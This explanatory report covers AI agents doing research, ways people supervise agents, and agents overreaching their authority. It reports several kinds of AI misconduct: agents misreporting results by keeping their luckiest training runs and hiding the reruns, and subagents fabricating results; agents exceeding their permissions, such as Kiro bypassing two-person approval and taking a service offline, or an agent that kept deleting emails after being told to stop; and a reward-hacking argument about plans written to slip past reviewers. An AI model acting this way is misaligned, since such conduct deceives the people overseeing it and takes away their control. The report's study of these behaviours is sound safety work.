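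Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source harness. It had $3,000 to spend on model use, extra money for graphics processors, a virtual machine and web access. The researchers gave it five days and then added a sixth. It could delegate work to subagents and send drafts to AI reviewers.

The authors rejected both papers, giving the persona paper 2 out of 6 and the TabPFN paper 1 out of 6. David Africa, who reviewed the persona paper, called its experiments and methods "bizarre". Nguyen objected that the other agent had tried a few signals from inside TabPFN, found none that worked and concluded that no such signal could work. The agent's own alarm beat two existing methods on artificially altered data, but its score fell from 0.76 to 0.60 on real changes (guessing would score 0.5).

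The engineering went much better. The agents reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired four rented machines that kept crashing because a system folder was missing. The researchers had to fix one bug in the harness, but the agents solved every other technical problem. Nine of eleven colleagues surveyed beforehand expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. Both reviewers also found the agents' initial hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

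Kirgis and colleagues read the trajectories and identified five recurring failures:

1. **Poor judgement of what a good paper needs.** The agents rejected promising ideas after small tests on synthetic or hand-picked data, then presented the negative results as important findings.
2. **Uncreative responses to criticism.** AI reviewers never recommended acceptance in the agents' own review rounds, but the agents mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of redesigning the experiments.
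3. **No fresh start.** The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours. With more than 100 hours left, it never tried a fundamentally different one.
4. **Poor use of time and money.** Both agents spent less than half of their model budget, and one declared its paper finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection.
5. **Forgotten instructions.** The persona agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both papers also exceeded the conference's page limit, which would have disqualified them.

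The agents did not invent better results to hide these problems, and they dropped attractive claims when the evidence contradicted them. Subagents made up or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught every case.

Kirgis and colleagues then repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, in case the model or the harness had caused the earlier problems. This agent found a real dataset, but again ran experiments that were too small and produced no new method. It also spent its $3,000 budget too fast, using it up in just over two days, with only a few hundred dollars of it left for writing the paper.

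### How much two cases can show

Two rejections are weak evidence of how often agents would fail. An agent that succeeded on 30% of such questions would fail both about half the time (0.7² = 0.49). The trajectories are more informative because they contain the same mistakes on unrelated subjects and with two different models.

The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they might have preferred their own approach to the question. They also co-authored the evaluation, whose core team discloses that some members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. These are good reasons to distrust a close decision, but the marks were not close. An AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper and a review form raised many of the same objections. This is limited support for the human reviewers' judgment, because nobody tested whether the AI reviewer would have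 accepted a good paper.

The task may have made the agents look worse. They had to submit a paper and could not report that they had failed to answer the question, which may have encouraged them to present failed experiments as a negative finding. The human authors had also spent much longer and used far more computation, but agents that left most of their budget unused would probably not have gained much from a larger one.

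### AI-written papers under peer review

Blind peer review avoids some of these biases, and AI-written papers have passed it. In 2025, Sakana AI submitted three papers by its AI Scientist-v2 system to a workshop at ICLR, another machine-learning conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and Sakana withdrew it as agreed beforehand. The same year, ACL, a leading conference on language processing, accepted a paper by Intology's Zochi system, though people had helped prepare the manuscript and respond to reviewers.

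A paper's acceptance is weak evidence of research ability. Kirgis and colleagues point out that NeurIPS tested its review process in 2014 and 2021 by sending the same papers to two committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Reviewers have only a few hours and do not have to check every technical detail.

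A developer can also generate many papers cheaply and announce only the successes. If a weak paper has a 10% chance of being accepted, a developer who submits 20 has an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted. One success out of three disclosed submissions is therefore more informative than one success out of an unknown number. Even so, a workshop usually has a lower standard than the main conference.

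### Epoch AI's invention test

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test that combines an open-ended search with a measurable result. Epoch AI asked two agents to invent a post-training method that would beat a strong existing one. It compared their gains with those from Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method, invented by humans, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither agent had seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time and no internet access.

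GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower. Over similar training times, it achieved only 15% of SDPO's gain, and that improvement seems to have come from methods the model already had access to. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance. That result may understate what the model could do, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in advanced AI research, according to Kirgis and colleagues.

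Both agents exaggerated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the luckiest, although they acknowledged in their reasoning that this would inflate the scores. Fable 5 described its purpose as "to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned the repeated runs only in passing in its write-up, and Sol did not mention them in its own. The agents in the shadow evaluations had behaved more honestly, perhaps partly because they had no single score to raise.

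Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra got the highest score by partly reimplementing SDPO, without naming it in the write-up. Fable 5.1 tried to implement it but gave up after several failed experiments. Neither fully matched the original result, so implementing a known idea was also difficult.

The comparison sets a high standard because SDPO is a successful invention, and most human attempts to improve a training method presumably achieve less. But newer models also fall short on more ordinary work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the organization's standard for employees.

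### Faster progress at Anthropic

The same kind of model may already be speeding up research considerably at the AI company Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on unusual access to the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked there for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing and AI use.

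METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. It attributed most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, to AI, but considered that share very uncertain too.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025 it has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

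Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Readers therefore cannot check the 80% figure themselves, though METR could disclose the removal and publish its main conclusions. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

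The acceleration may be smaller, or AI may be less responsible for it. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the earlier scores were too low, 1.9 is probably an overestimate.

The move to reasoning models may also have contributed. Epoch AI had already found that reasoning models were improving two to three times as fast as other models. METR's baseline period includes models of both kinds, so part of the later acceleration could come from a better training method, regardless of whether people or AI did the research.

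In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) interprets the assessment as a sign of very rapid change. Anthropic's safety policy defines "dramatic acceleration" as progress that is, plausibly because of AI, twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the hidden evidence, thinks Anthropic has already crossed that threshold. If the acceleration feeds on itself, Cotra argues, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Whether that happens depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find, which cannot be determined from the public evidence.

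Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, finds the doubling unsurprising and emphasises that METR saw no clear bottleneck to further acceleration. Mowshowitz concedes that public models alone could fit a different account, in which progress was steady apart from one jump when Claude Mythos appeared. Scores from Anthropic's unreleased models make that account hard to defend, but outsiders cannot test those models.

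*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) is mainly about disclosure. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic described the acceleration as "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that it had exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators, so "about two" would have been a better public description.

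The public evidence makes some acceleration likely, but it supports a figure of exactly two much less strongly. Readers have to rely largely on METR's judgement for how much of the acceleration is due to AI.

### How both findings can be true

An agent can save a researcher a lot of time even if it cannot do the research alone. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, with eight spent on code, data and experiments and two on choosing the question and judging the results. If agents cut the eight weeks to one, the researcher finishes in three weeks, more than three times as fast. An agent given the whole project might still fail because it cannot choose the question and judge the results.

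Benchmarks also reward the kind of progress agents are best at. An AI company can raise many scores by improving data, fixing training programs and tuning known methods, as Athanor's agents did with a much smaller model. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much progress at leading companies depends on open-ended research. They also cite OpenAI's statement that GPT-5.6 Sol saved researchers several weeks by helping to post-train a smaller model, which is a task with a clear goal.

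Some of the difference may come from the models and the people using them. Anthropic's staff have unreleased models, plenty of computing power and colleagues who can stop a bad experiment. The shadow evaluations used public models that had to work alone.

Research labour may have sped up more than overall progress. Cotra estimates how much more in three steps:

1. Progress comes from greater computing power and better algorithms. If the two contribute equally and only the work on algorithms speeds up, it must go three times as fast to double progress overall, since (1 + 3)/2 = 2. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three.
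2. Better algorithms require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model that gives the two equal importance, output grows with the square root of labour. Labour must therefore become four to nine times as productive.
3. Researchers find the easiest ideas first, so keeping up the faster pace takes more and more work. Cotra suggests that the speed-up in labour may now be about tenfold, but calls this very uncertain.

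Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold, but this agreement adds little support. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) judged the company's staff survey to be weak evidence, partly because the sample was small and people find it hard to answer such questions accurately.

A July calculation from METR (2026) gives a smaller figure for coding agents alone. It starts from an eightfold rise in code output at Anthropic. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, a similar model predicts that total output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. This assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and that AI helps with nothing else.

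A tenfold speed-up is harder to reconcile with the shadow evaluations than a doubling of progress. In the ten-week example, the researcher would be only five times as fast even if engineering were instant, because two weeks of judgement would remain. A tenfold speed-up would require either that judgement take up a smaller share of Anthropic's research than it does in the example, or that its agents also help people make judgements faster. The agents could do this by suggesting ideas and finding objections, as those in the shadow evaluations did, while people still make the decisions.

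### Dividing a project between person and agent

It is practical to delegate one stage of the project at a time. Epoch AI has divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. The hydrologist needs only a short version of that list for the question about cool water.

| Stage | Agent's work | Person's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a question | Review the literature and propose several explanations | Which one to test, and what result would count against it |
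| Run the first tests | Prepare data, write code and report what size of effect each test could detect | Whether a failed test is good enough to rule out an explanation |
| Spend the rest of the budget | Run larger tests and list the failed approaches | Whether to continue, redesign or start again |
| Write the report | Draft it, rerun the analysis and collect objections | Which objections are fatal, and whether the conclusions follow |

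Reviews should come before decisions that are hard to reverse, not at fixed times. The persona agent settled on a method after five hours, so a review on the third day would have been too late. The best time for a first review is when the agent is about to drop an explanation or commit to one. The agent should have to show the test it ran, how much data it used and which alternatives it has not tried.

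The harness should enforce these stops, because an agent may forget an instruction to wait. Kirgis and colleagues blocked their agents from writing for the first 48 hours, but a subagent could lift the block if it judged that the agents had explored enough. That decision is important enough that a person should have to make it.

If an approach has failed, the person can start a new agent with an empty context window. It should receive the original question, the data and a short list of failed tests, but not the old draft, which might lead it to the same approach. The agents in the shadow evaluations could have used subagents in this way but rarely did.

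AI reviewers can collect objections before a person reads the draft, but they are less useful for deciding which objections matter. The reviewers listed serious faults beside minor ones, and both agents treated them alike and gave too much weight to the most lenient reviewer. A person can pick out the one or two fatal objections and require the agents to run a new experiment instead of adding another caveat.

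In the hydrologist's project, review would be most valuable when the agent first proposes to rule out shade. The hydrologist could ask how large an effect the comparison of six stations with six others could have detected. The agent can calculate this in minutes, and would find that it needs a different test.

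## Supervising an agent while it works

A person should review a research project at a few important decisions. Between reviews, an agent may edit files, run programs and send messages hundreds of times, and some of these actions can do damage before anyone sees the result. The user has to decide which actions need a person's approval and how to stop the agent if something goes wrong.

### Six ways to supervise

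Most harnesses let the user combine several of these methods.

| Method | What it catches best | What it costs or misses |
|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | A single, obviously harmful command | Constant interruptions, and harm spread over many innocent-looking steps |
| Approve a plan | A wrong approach, before the work starts | Actions that depart from the plan |
| Approve only listed kinds of action | Known dangers, such as deletions or payments | Dangers that nobody listed |
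| Watch and interrupt | A run that is going in the wrong direction | Attention for the whole run, and actions too quick to stop |
| Let the agent stop and ask | Vague requests and missing information | Mistakes that the agent does not recognise |
| Review at the end | Faults in the finished work | Damage done along the way |

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes how some of these methods work as settings in Claude Code. In manual mode, the user must approve most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. A second mode lets the agent edit files without approval, and a third has it explore the code and plan before changing anything. Another mode, meant for scripts that run unattended, allows only tools the user has approved in advance. The most permissive mode skips nearly all checks, and Anthropic recommends it only inside isolated containers and virtual machines.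 A rule that forbids a particular tool applies in every mode.

Auto mode is a form of auto-approval in which a second model, called the classifier, reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. The agent can act without asking a person before each step, but the classifier can block its actions.

### The cost of attention

Suppose the hydrologist asks an agent to recheck ten years of readings, make corrections in a copy, and update a database that other researchers use. Of the run's 200 actions, 130 only read files or calculate something, 64 change files in the copy, and six affect something outside the copy, such as the database.

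*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) gives a rough idea of how long approvals take. In its experiment, people who had to approve or refuse 18 actions took an average of 142 seconds for all 18, or about eight seconds each. That is long enough to read a one-sentence description but not a fifty-line script. The other times in this table are guesses.

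| Arrangement | Decisions | Time for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything quickly | 200 | 8 seconds | 27 minutes |
| Approve everything with more care | 200 | 30 seconds | 100 minutes |
| Approve every change | 70 | 30 seconds | 35 minutes |
| Approve a plan and the six outside actions | 7 | 10 minutes for the plan, 2 for each action | 22 minutes |

These totals leave out the time the agent spends waiting. If the hydrologist is doing other work and takes two minutes to notice each request, 200 requests add 6 hours and 40 minutes to the run, while seven add 14 minutes.

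The last arrangement takes the least time to supervise and gives the riskiest actions the most attention, but 194 actions run without review. This is reasonable only if those actions cannot affect anything outside the copy, so the harness should keep the database password from the agent until the hydrologist approves an update.

### How often people catch a dangerous command

People approve almost everything an agent asks to do. In March, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported that users approved 93% of Claude Code's requests. By August the share was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are safe, so a careful reviewer would approve most of them too. To test how carefully people review requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway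 through each session, the software replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command.

Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so asking them to check the classifier's decisions would have added very little.

The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. If those rates held for the hydrologist's 200 actions, and a dangerous command was equally likely at any point, the chance of catching it would be about 8%:

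(50 × 17% + 150 × 5%) / 200 = 8%

Fatigue may not explain the whole decline. People who approve without reading get through requests faster, so they may have made up a larger share of the group that reached 50 requests.

The testers also had no project of their own at risk, so a developer with access to a live database might pay more attention than they did. Anthropic's data from real sessions are consistent with the experiment. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These figures are harder to interpret than the experiment's results because users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

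Anthropic made auto mode the default on most Claude Code plans in August. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that constant confirmation requests do not make people behave safely. But he objects that auto mode still let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent tests. His example is a software package whose instructions include downloading some files before running its tests. The download command looks like ordinary preparation even if the download is a malicious program that sends out private data.

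People seem to examine plans more closely than single commands. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see, though some of these rejections may just be requests for a small addition. A plan is written in ordinary language and concerns what the user wants, so it is easier to judge than a shell command.

Even an expert who reads a plan carefully may adopt the agent's preferences. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 professional analysts study a policy's effects with a coding agent. For each of four analytical decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Asked to justify their choices afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent. Both options were reasonable, so following the agent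 was not a mistake, but the coin flip mostly determined choices that the analysts were supposed to make using their own judgement. The hydrologist could reduce this influence by writing down a preferred method before reading the agent's plan.

### Rules written in advance

A user can also set one rule for a whole kind of action, such as forbidding all deletions. Yan tested whether such rules help people without a software background. The 113 participants supervised a simulated assistant through one day of emails, an airport trip and some tidying up afterwards. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the day's tasks. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had authorised, whether or not they did harm. For instance, the assistant tried to read the user's bank transactions and to buy a $25 airport lounge pass.

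One group approved or refused every action. In a second group, a model let some actions run and referred the rest to the participant. People in the third group first wrote four rules, one each for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never".

| Method | Requests per person | Overreach blocked | Total time |
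|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| Model refers some actions | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| Participant's own rules | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds |

The group with its own rules blocked the least overreach. Its difference from the group that approved every action remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but its difference from the second group did not. Most necessary actions went ahead in all three groups, and people felt equally in control.

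The rules gave little protection because they settled few actions automatically. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most of the overreach came back to them as requests, and they approved 67% of those. People who had to review every action approved only 40% of the overreach. The two figures are not fully comparable, because participants who chose "never" for an action received no request about it. But that does not explain the whole difference, since 60% of the overreach in the group with rules still went ahead when actions allowed or blocked automatically are counted.

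The clearest missed opportunity to block overreach was on reading private information, where only 10 of 35 people chose "never". That choice would have blocked two overreach actions without hindering any of the day's tasks, since none required private information. But people did not know in advance what the day would involve, and "ask" must have seemed the cautious choice.

In the second group, the model referred all seven overreach actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them. Detecting every questionable action therefore protects users only if they then decide well. Some approvals were reasonable, though. The overreach action approved most often was a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome.

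No real money or data was at risk, and the session took about 11 minutes. The three methods differed in several ways, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of writing rules. Yan added more people to the rules group after the initial random assignment, but the result was similar without them.

A rule saves the user's attention only when it allows or forbids an action without asking. The hydrologist could forbid any change to the original readings, allow all changes to the copy and keep "ask" for the shared database. Yan suggests that software could propose narrower rules based on a user's past decisions. After the user approves several messages to one colleague, it might offer to allow messages to that colleague while still asking about new recipients.

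### How people supervise in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analysed millions of interactions with agents, using data from two sources. Claude Code provided complete sessions, but it is a single product used mostly for software work. Anthropic's public API, which other companies' programs use to access its models, covered thousands of customers but showed only separate tool calls. The researchers could not read the records themselves for privacy reasons, so Claude classified them.

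In Claude Code, a turn begins when the agent starts work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then fell somewhat.

People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions used it in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to monitoring the agent and intervening when necessary.

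That is plausible, but experienced users may also give agents harder work, which needs more correction. Interruptions also don't always prevent mistakes. In about 32% of interruptions, the user supplied missing technical information or a correction, while 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. The data also cannot show how often users should have interrupted but did not.

Claude Code also stopped to ask for clarification, and on complex tasks it did so more often than people interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping, in 35% of cases, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. Such questions take little of the user's attention, but they depend on the agent recognising its own uncertainty. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

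The study sampled 998,481 tool calls from the public API. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of them, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, one or two of the hydrologist's 200 actions would be irreversible, few enough to examine properly. Some agents would take many more irreversible actions, because the average combines programs that mostly edit code with programs that answer customers.

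The 73% is best treated as an upper limit, because the researchers found that Claude had sometimes classified tool calls as having human involvement when they had none. But some customers may review the work later, where Anthropic can't see it. Human involvement also appeared less often in complex work (67% of tool calls) than in the simplest tasks (87%). All these figures come from one company, and nearly half of the API calls were for software engineering, where people can test the result before using it.

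Newer figures from Anthropic suggest that many users had given up on approvals before auto mode became the default. In its August report, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in the mode that skips nearly all checks. About half of active command-line users had written a rule allowing certain shell commands. Many of these rules allowed any Python program to run, and a Python program can do almost anything.

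Anthropic's agents now produce too much work for employees to read all of it. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, the company's interactive agents worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Many now build tools to monitor agents instead.

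### Who directs agents well

Knowledge of the subject seems to matter more than programming experience. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and classified them by who had made them. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. Each prompt led to about ten actions.

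Claude also rated each person's expertise in their task. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if they can tell the agent exactly which rules a script must enforce and notice when the script handles a case wrongly. Prompts from experts led to about 12 actions on average, compared with five for novices.

A session counted as a verified success if the model judged that the person had achieved their aim and there was firm evidence, such as passing tests. Novices reached this standard in 15% of sessions, and people rated intermediate or higher in 28% to 33%. In sessions where something had gone wrong, novices reached verified success 4% of the time, compared with 15% for experts, and abandoned 19% of sessions, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

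Occupation made less difference. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs had a verified success rate of 34%, compared with 29% for everyone else. So a hydrologist who knows how fast a river can warm may direct an agent's work on temperature data better than a programmer who does not.

Anthropic rated both expertise and success from the same records, which makes the ratings less reliable. One sign of expertise was whether the user corrected Claude more than Claude corrected the user, so a session that went badly could make its user look less expert. Anthropic compared sessions whose work was similar in kind and value, but this does not remove the problem. Anthropic also could not observe whether anyone later used the code or found a fault in it.

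People who believe they are checking an agent's work carefully can still miss hidden defects. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks to do with an agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly failed a check, and sometimes contained a defect that the checks missed. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while feeling very confident. Some ran only general checks that could not have revealed the defect, while others saw evidence of it but misread it.

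In earlier interviews by Dissanayake and colleagues with 12 regular AI users, one person described long exchanges made up mostly of "yes", "no" and requests to fix whatever had failed. Someone can send many messages or approvals like these without evaluating anything, so a high number of them is poor evidence of good supervision.

### Whether supervision wears people down

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that working with agents weakens the abilities that supervision requires. Their argument has four main steps:

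1. A supervisor has to follow the agent's plan, know what it has already done and judge each action as an expert would. Agents produce text and actions faster than people can take them in.
2. Most requests are harmless, so people start to approve them by habit and lose track of the work.
3. People who delegate a task get less practice at it, and beginners may never learn it properly.
4. A person is most needed in rare and unfamiliar failures, which demand exactly the attention and skill that have declined.

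The argument extends the "irony of automation" that Bainbridge described in 1983, in which operators become less prepared to take over as the machine does more. Mitchell and colleagues add that training could make this worse. If a company treats approvals as a sign of good work, reinforcement learning may favour plans that sound confident and are easy to skim. This would be a form of reward hacking, in which the agent earns reward by getting plans past tired reviewers.

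The evidence for declining attention is stronger than the evidence for lost skill. Anthropic's testers got worse as requests accumulated, even if fatigue was only part of the reason. Mitchell and colleagues base their claim about lost skill largely on research into other kinds of automation, people's own reports and an early study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. To test that claim directly, researchers would have to spend months following people who supervise agents and measure whether they catch fewer mistakes over time.

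One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while the work continues. This makes adapting harder but not impossible, and the experienced Claude Code users who approve less and interrupt more may already be doing it.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that supervisors record their own view before seeing the agent's, review related changes together and regularly do some of the work without AI. An organisation can rotate reviewers and make sure they do not personally benefit from an approval. It can also plant known errors to see whether reviewers find them. The hydrologist's colleague could convert one week of readings in the copy to Fahrenheit and see whether the hydrologist notices. Such tests measure attention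 directly, but they are a form of workplace surveillance, and managers could misuse the results.

Anthropic's February study is more optimistic. It argues that supervisors do not need to approve every action, as long as they are "in a position to intervene when it matters", and advises governments against requiring step-by-step approval. Mitchell and colleagues also want to save people's attention for decisions that need it. They disagree mainly over whether a person who has stopped approving actions will still know when to step in.

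The experiments suggest that this depends on whether the failure is visible. In the hydrologist's project, the harness could compare each station's monthly averages before and after every change, and pause the run if any average moved by more than a degree. The hydrologist would then have a specific reason to look while the old file was still easy to restore. A small error spread over many readings could still go unnoticed.

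Intervention also has to work quickly. Yan mentions a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting, but it started deleting messages from a real inbox anyway and did not stop when told to. A typed instruction works only if the model follows it. A stop control in the harness can end the process and cut off the agent's access regardless of the model's output, but it cannot recall a sent email. Monitoring is therefore a sensible default for actions the user can undo, while the few irreversible ones need approval beforehand. The approver should see what will change and who it will affect, and have enough time to consider it.

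### Legal duties and company rules

The EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, which include software for screening job applicants. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise the duty, people must be able to monitor the system for anomalies, intervene, and interpret, override or reverse its output. They must also stay alert to the danger of relying on it too much, which someone who approves requests by habit is unlikely to do. These duties do not apply yet, because an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

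Some companies are also working on rules for stopping agents. In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct that requires its models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) notes that the company was not yet using the draft in training. In October, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that an authorised person should always be able to stop a model mid-task, according to The Next Web's *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks* (2026). Neither the draft nor the speech guarantees that a particular product has a working stop control, so an organisation that uses agents should test the control before a long run and decide who may use it when the person who started the run is away.

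## When agents go beyond what they were asked to do

An agent can fail because it can't do a task or because it does something it isn't authorized to do. Suppose the hydrologist asks for a list of duplicate files in a shared folder. The agent might miss half of them because it can't read an old file format, which is a failure of ability. If it instead lists them all and then deletes them, it has overstepped its authority, even if every deleted file was a duplicate.

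A more capable model should produce a better list, but it may be just as likely to delete the files. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) judged completion and overreach separately in 6,864 agent runs.

| | Stayed within authority | Overreached |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the task | 5,118 (74.6%) | 1,209 (17.6%) |
| Did not complete it | 431 (6.3%) | 106 (1.5%) |

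These agents would have scored 92.2% on a test that measured only task completion. Combinations of model and harness that completed more tasks did not overreach any more or less often than the others. In one run, a user asked for this quarter's target figure, which was in the agent's workspace. The agent, running Gemini 3.8 Flash, searched outside the workspace, read a private finance file and kept exploring until it ran out of steps.

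### Why agents overreach without an attacker

People often leave limits out of a request because they seem obvious. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen for about $31. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) collects this and many other incidents from public databases.

Agents also tend to have more access than a task needs. When Amazon's coding agent Kiro was assigned to fix a bug, it inherited an engineer's elevated access and bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems. It deleted and recreated an environment, which took an Amazon cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

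Obstacles are a third cause. Developers want an agent to keep going after an error, but the same persistence can lead it to use somebody else's password when its own doesn't work. Training may encourage this if the reward depends only on the final result. *SNARE* (2026) points out that ordinary coding benchmarks count a run as successful even if it had unauthorised side effects.

A fourth cause is the loss of an instruction when the harness summarises old context.

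### AuthorizationBench

Zhang and colleagues built their benchmark, AuthorizationBench, from 44 documented cases of overreach. Each task has an instruction, conditions for completing it, and a list of actions that count as overreach. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. Posting on the forum from the user's account counts as overreach.

The researchers varied the setting, the stakes and the source of pressure to produce 286 tasks in areas such as travel, finance and healthcare. Their software did not block the forbidden actions, but an agent could complete every task without taking them. A simulated user answered the agent's questions and refused any forbidden action it proposed, but gave no warnings in advance.

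Each task contains one of 14 triggers, meaning circumstances that push an agent to exceed its authority. Five come from the user's own instructions or settings, and nine come from elsewhere. The examples in this table are invented.

| Source | Trigger | Example |
|---|---|---|
| User | Vague limits | "Tidy the data folder" does not say which files |
| User | Two possible meanings | "Clear the warnings" could mean fix them or delete them |
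| User | An old instruction that no longer applies | Last month's permission to overwrite an archive is still in memory |
| User | Conflicting goals with no ranking | "Include every station" and "use only complete records" |
| User | Conflicting permissions | A setting allows uploads, but today's request forbids them |
| Surroundings | Information from another session | The agent reuses an old list of recipients |
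| Surroundings | Too much input | Thousands of log entries bury an early limit |
| Surroundings | Something tempting next to the task | A colleague's file contains an obvious error |
| Surroundings | An inconvenient proper route | The approved export takes ten steps and a shortcut takes one |
| Surroundings | Changed software | A command that used to preview changes now makes them |
| Surroundings | Changed social setting | A private discussion now includes an outside contractor |
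| Surroundings | Persuasion by someone without authority | A colleague says the data must go out today |
| Attacker | A planted command | A web page tells the agent to send a file |
| Attacker | Forged authority | A fake policy permits sending the file |

Zhang and colleagues tested four models, each with low and high reasoning effort, in three harnesses. Agents overreached in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both with high effort in OpenAI's harness. More reasoning lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's average rate from 17.0% to 13.9% but raised Claude Sonnet 5's from 16.2% to 19.6%, so it did not reliably reduce overreach.

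Ordinary pressures caused more overreach than attacks did, possibly because developers have focused safety training on attacks and harmful outcomes. In 87 pairs of tasks that differed mainly in whether the trigger was ordinary or malicious, the overreach rate was 23.5% with an ordinary trigger and 17.6% with a malicious one. Of all the overreach, 36.6% occurred in tasks where it would cause no direct harm to safety or privacy, so testing only for such harm would have missed it.

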